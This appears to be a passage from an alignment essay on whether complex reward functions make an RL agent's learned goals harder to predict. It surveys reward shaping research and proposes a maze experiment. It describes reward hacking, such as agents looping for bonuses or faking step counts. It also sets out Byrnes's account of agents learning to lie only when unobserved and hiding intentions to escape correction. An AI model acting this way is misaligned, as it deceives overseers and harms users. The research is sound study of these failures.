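The example is artificial, but an agent trained with a learned reward function on the video game Montezuma's Revenge did something similar. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key that would complete the level. The reward function gave a high score for being near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

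These cases only partly support premise 7. The agents did what their reward functions rewarded, and someone who had worked out the best policy beforehand could have predicted the result. The extra term made the best policy harder to work out by eye. Doubling a single reward doesn't change the best policy, but when there are two rewards, their ratio matters. In the three-state example, the best policy is to make full rounds when the halfway reward is 0.9 and to stop when it is 1.1.

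Leaving out the hints doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. The agent in the keys and chests game pursued keys as an end in themselves, even though its reward function never mentioned them.

### Extra terms that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints without changing the best policy. Each state s has a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus already described for the coin game:

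F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent takes three steps, from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode ends at s₃ and the designer has set the potential there to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The bonuses therefore change the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, so the best path stays the same.

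On Klassen's track, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9 at successive positions. A forward move still gets a bonus of 3, but a backward move now gets a penalty of 3. Going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, the same as with no bonus, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states changes the best policy in some environments, though it may be harmless in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies.

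The theorem shows that a reward function can become much longer without changing which policies are best. A designer could fill a table with a million arbitrary potentials and add the resulting bonuses to the reward for reaching a coin. The new reward function would take a million more numbers to write down but have exactly the same best policies. A short bonus can still change behaviour, as the one-line bonus that sent the bicycle in circles did. If every trained agent followed a best policy in every situation, potential-based bonuses could never make its behaviour harder to predict, however long they were.

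### What a cancelled hint can still change

Real agents stop learning before they find the best policy, and several policies may earn the same return in training. The theorem doesn't predict which of these a network will learn, or what the network will do out of distribution.

In CoinRun's original training levels, a bonus for getting closer to the coin would reward the agent for nearly every step to the right. The agent might then learn to run right sooner, before training had taught the network to detect coins. If the coin were elsewhere in some levels, the same bonus would guide the agent to the coin at every step and might help it learn the intended goal. In both cases, the best policy is the same with and without the bonus, so the theorem can't show whether the bonus would help the agent learn the intended goal.

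Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that potential-based bonuses can have the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates of the return. It compares a Q-learning agent that receives the bonuses with one that receives none but has the potentials built into its initial estimates. The two agents make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies they behave identically.

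This makes premise 7 harder to state. One of these learners has a long reward function and blank initial estimates, and the other has a short reward function and informative initial estimates. They learn the same things, so a forecast of the second learner's behaviour based only on its reward function leaves out information that the first learner's reward function contains. A large network can't set each estimate separately, so the match may not be exact for large networks. But a pretrained model has also learned a great deal before it receives any reward, so a short reward function doesn't make the whole training process simple.

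Equivalent reward functions can differ in how easy they are to learn from. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, describe an environment with two states. Each step gives a reward of 0.89 in the worse state and 0.90 in the better one, whether or not the agent tries to leave, so the immediate reward doesn't show which action is better. Shaping the reward with suitable potentials makes trying to leave give 0.895 in both states. The agent then gets a higher immediate reward for trying to leave the worse state and for staying in the better one.

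Dai and Walter measure difficulty by how much reward an agent must give up to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. They prove that, in a large class of environments, potential-based shaping can change this amount by at most a factor of two. This limits how much shaping can change their guarantees about learning speed, but not how much it could change an agent's choice between two goals that earn the same return.

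### Rewards that depend only on outward behaviour

Byrnes gives a reason to want richer reward functions. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what someone could observe from outside, such as the agent's actions or the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist. He argues that these functions can't distinguish "do not lie" from "do not get caught lying", because a lie that nobody detects receives no penalty.

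Suppose an agent gains 1 from a successful lie and loses 10 if someone catches it, and that it can tell when someone will check. Lying only when nobody will check then earns more than never lying, because the agent gains 1 from each lie and avoids the penalty. In CoinRun, reaching the wall and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so training favoured neither goal, but here it favours the one that the designer doesn't want.

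Byrnes expects the agent to gradually come to see secretly breaking rules as good, and eventually to look for chances to escape human control. His argument is mainly about future AI that learns much as the brain does, but he thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

The argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its strength. If undetected lies are rare in training, an honest agent loses very little reward, and training may leave it honest. How quickly the agent learned to exploit the gaps would depend on how often it tried to and whether it could recognize them.

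Adding more behavioural rules wouldn't solve this problem, because an undetected lie would escape even a thousand penalties for different kinds of lie. Byrnes thinks the reward has to respond to what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do. For example, people can feel pleased when they realize that a remark they heard an hour ago was a compliment, even though nothing around them has changed. They can also feel bad about the suffering of someone far away.

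Byrnes uses a spider to illustrate how this might work. Evolution could build a circuit that responds to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of view. If the response depended only on sight, a person could stop the bad feeling by closing their eyes. He suggests that the brain learns to recognize thoughts related to the original trigger and sends real reward signals in response to them.

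In Byrnes's account of compassion, the brain learns what a person is when other people are present, and largely stops updating this knowledge when they are absent. The knowledge still affects reward then, so most people don't learn that it is fine to harm friends who aren't there. He calls this description oversimplified, and nobody has built an artificial agent that works this way. A reward that depended on detecting an agent's thoughts could also have gaps, because the agent might learn to think in ways that the detector misreads.

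If Byrnes is right, a more complicated reward function could rule out a goal that a simpler one encourages. This would make it easier to get an honest agent, but wouldn't necessarily make an agent's goals easier to predict. Byrnes predicts quite confidently what a behaviorist reward would produce. When a reader asked about the alternative, he agreed that a good reward function might have adjustable settings whose best values are very hard to predict without trial and error. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, and he thinks nearly all of those drives cause serious psychological problems at either extreme. An AI might also care about other AIs and not about humans.

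### Fitting desires to the reward

The effect of a reward function also depends on how closely training fits the agent's desires to it. Byrnes describes a trade-off between *over-sculpting* and *under-sculpting* those desires. An over-sculpted agent wants something so close to the reward that it exploits every mistake in the reward function. If human approval counts towards the reward, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

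One remedy would be to stop updating the agent's desires before they fit that closely. People do something like this when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Their reward circuits would respond strongly to it, but they act on values they learned earlier and so avoid the experience that could change those values. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time would be too crude, and that selective pauses would create other problems. The agent's desires would depend on the order of its experiences, and it would have to extend half-formed concepts to situations its training had never covered.

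If an agent's desires closely fit the reward function, a forecaster can more easily predict them from that function, including any desires that come from its mistakes. A looser fit may make the agent safer from those mistakes, but the forecaster then has to know what the agent had experienced when the updates stopped. Byrnes notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms would produce a reward-maximizing agent after unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent had fully explored. Outside those conditions, he thinks the result depends on the details.

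A short reward function would therefore help a forecaster most when training had fitted the agent to it almost perfectly, which is also when anything the designer left out of the function would do the most damage.

### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) favour *grounded* rewards, which come from measured outcomes, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, carbon dioxide levels for a climate agent, or a person's report of whether a cake was tasty. They mainly want to make agents more capable. If an expert scores an agent's advice before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover good ideas that the expert fails to appreciate.

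Each of these signals is simple, but the reward function that Silver and Sutton propose is more complicated. A neural network would take the user's request as input and choose or combine the relevant measurements. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps, and if they asked to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. Silver and Sutton expect that retraining this network partly on the user's satisfaction would correct cases where the reward doesn't match what the user wants.

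In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that an agent rewarded for a user's step count or hours of sleep could raise these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the user's step counter to a machine that shakes paint cans, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. Measuring results instead of asking an expert removes one source of error, but the reward still depends only on what the instruments record.

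Feedback might fix such faults one by one. Developers already train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary, and change the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. The agent might then hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it. Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton about whether continual adjustments to the reward will keep the agent from exploiting it as its abilities grow.

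The adjustments also make the agent's goals harder to predict. The reward for the same behaviour can change with the user's request and with earlier users' feedback, so there is no fixed function to read. A forecaster would have to predict how the reward network will change before predicting what the agent will learn from it. This is a better reason to expect trouble from complicated rewards than the number of terms alone, but Silver and Sutton describe a proposal and provide no trained agents on which to test the idea.

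### The missing experiment

Researchers do not seem to have run the experiment that premise 7 requires, which would vary only the reward's complexity and test which goal each agent learned.

In the closest study, *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a robotic arm and navigate 3D environments. Under the sparse reward, agents earned a reward only when they came within a certain distance of the goal. The dense version added a potential-based bonus for getting closer. Some agents had one version throughout, and others switched from sparse to dense or from dense to sparse. The bonus did not change which policies were best in any of the four cases.

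Agents that switched from sparse to dense rewards succeeded more often and learned from less experience. Their training also ended in flatter regions of parameter space, where small changes to the network reduce performance less. So reward functions with the same best policy can produce measurably different agents, and the order of those functions in training matters. But Park and colleagues compared success and learning and did not test which goal the agents had acquired. A flat region could contain agents with the intended goal or with a proxy goal.

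*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) deals with learned goals more directly. However, feedback from a language model can add information about what the designer wants, so an improvement could come from that information rather than from the reward's complexity.

A suitable experiment could use small mazes like those in which Brown and Young trained their agents. Every agent would train on the same mazes, where a coin is always next to a wall, with one of four reward functions:

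1. A reward of 1 for reaching the coin.
2. The same reward plus a potential-based bonus that takes one line to write, such as closeness to the coin.
3. The same reward plus a potential-based bonus from a long table of arbitrary numbers.
4. The same reward plus several ordinary bonuses that change the best policy, as the bicycle's bonus did.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of a dense reward, and comparing the second with the third would help show the effect of length. The arbitrary numbers might also make learning harder, so researchers would have to train each group until it earned about the same fraction of the best possible return. Otherwise an agent might look unpredictable only because it had learned less.

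They should then repeat the whole experiment with the coin away from the wall in a few of the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that changing the levels can change the learned goal even when the reward stays the same. The second set of agents would show whether a more complicated reward makes goals harder to predict only when the training levels fit more than one goal.

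Before the tests, all forecasters would receive a description of the mazes and the network, and some would also receive the reward function. They would estimate the probability that each agent goes to the coin, to the wall or to neither when the two are apart. Brown and Young's divergence score could measure their accuracy. Forecasters who don't see the reward function are needed for comparison, since a group of agents might be easy to predict simply because they all run to the wall. Premise 7 would gain support if seeing the reward function helped less as the function became more complicated, even among agents that had learned equally well.

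Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed about 40 minutes to train each agent in their simplified maze. At that speed, training 100 agents for each of the four reward functions would take about 270 hours on one machine, and the second set of mazes would double that. Results from such small networks might not apply to language models, but they would separate the effect of the reward's complexity from the effects of the environment and the learner, which the evidence so far does not.
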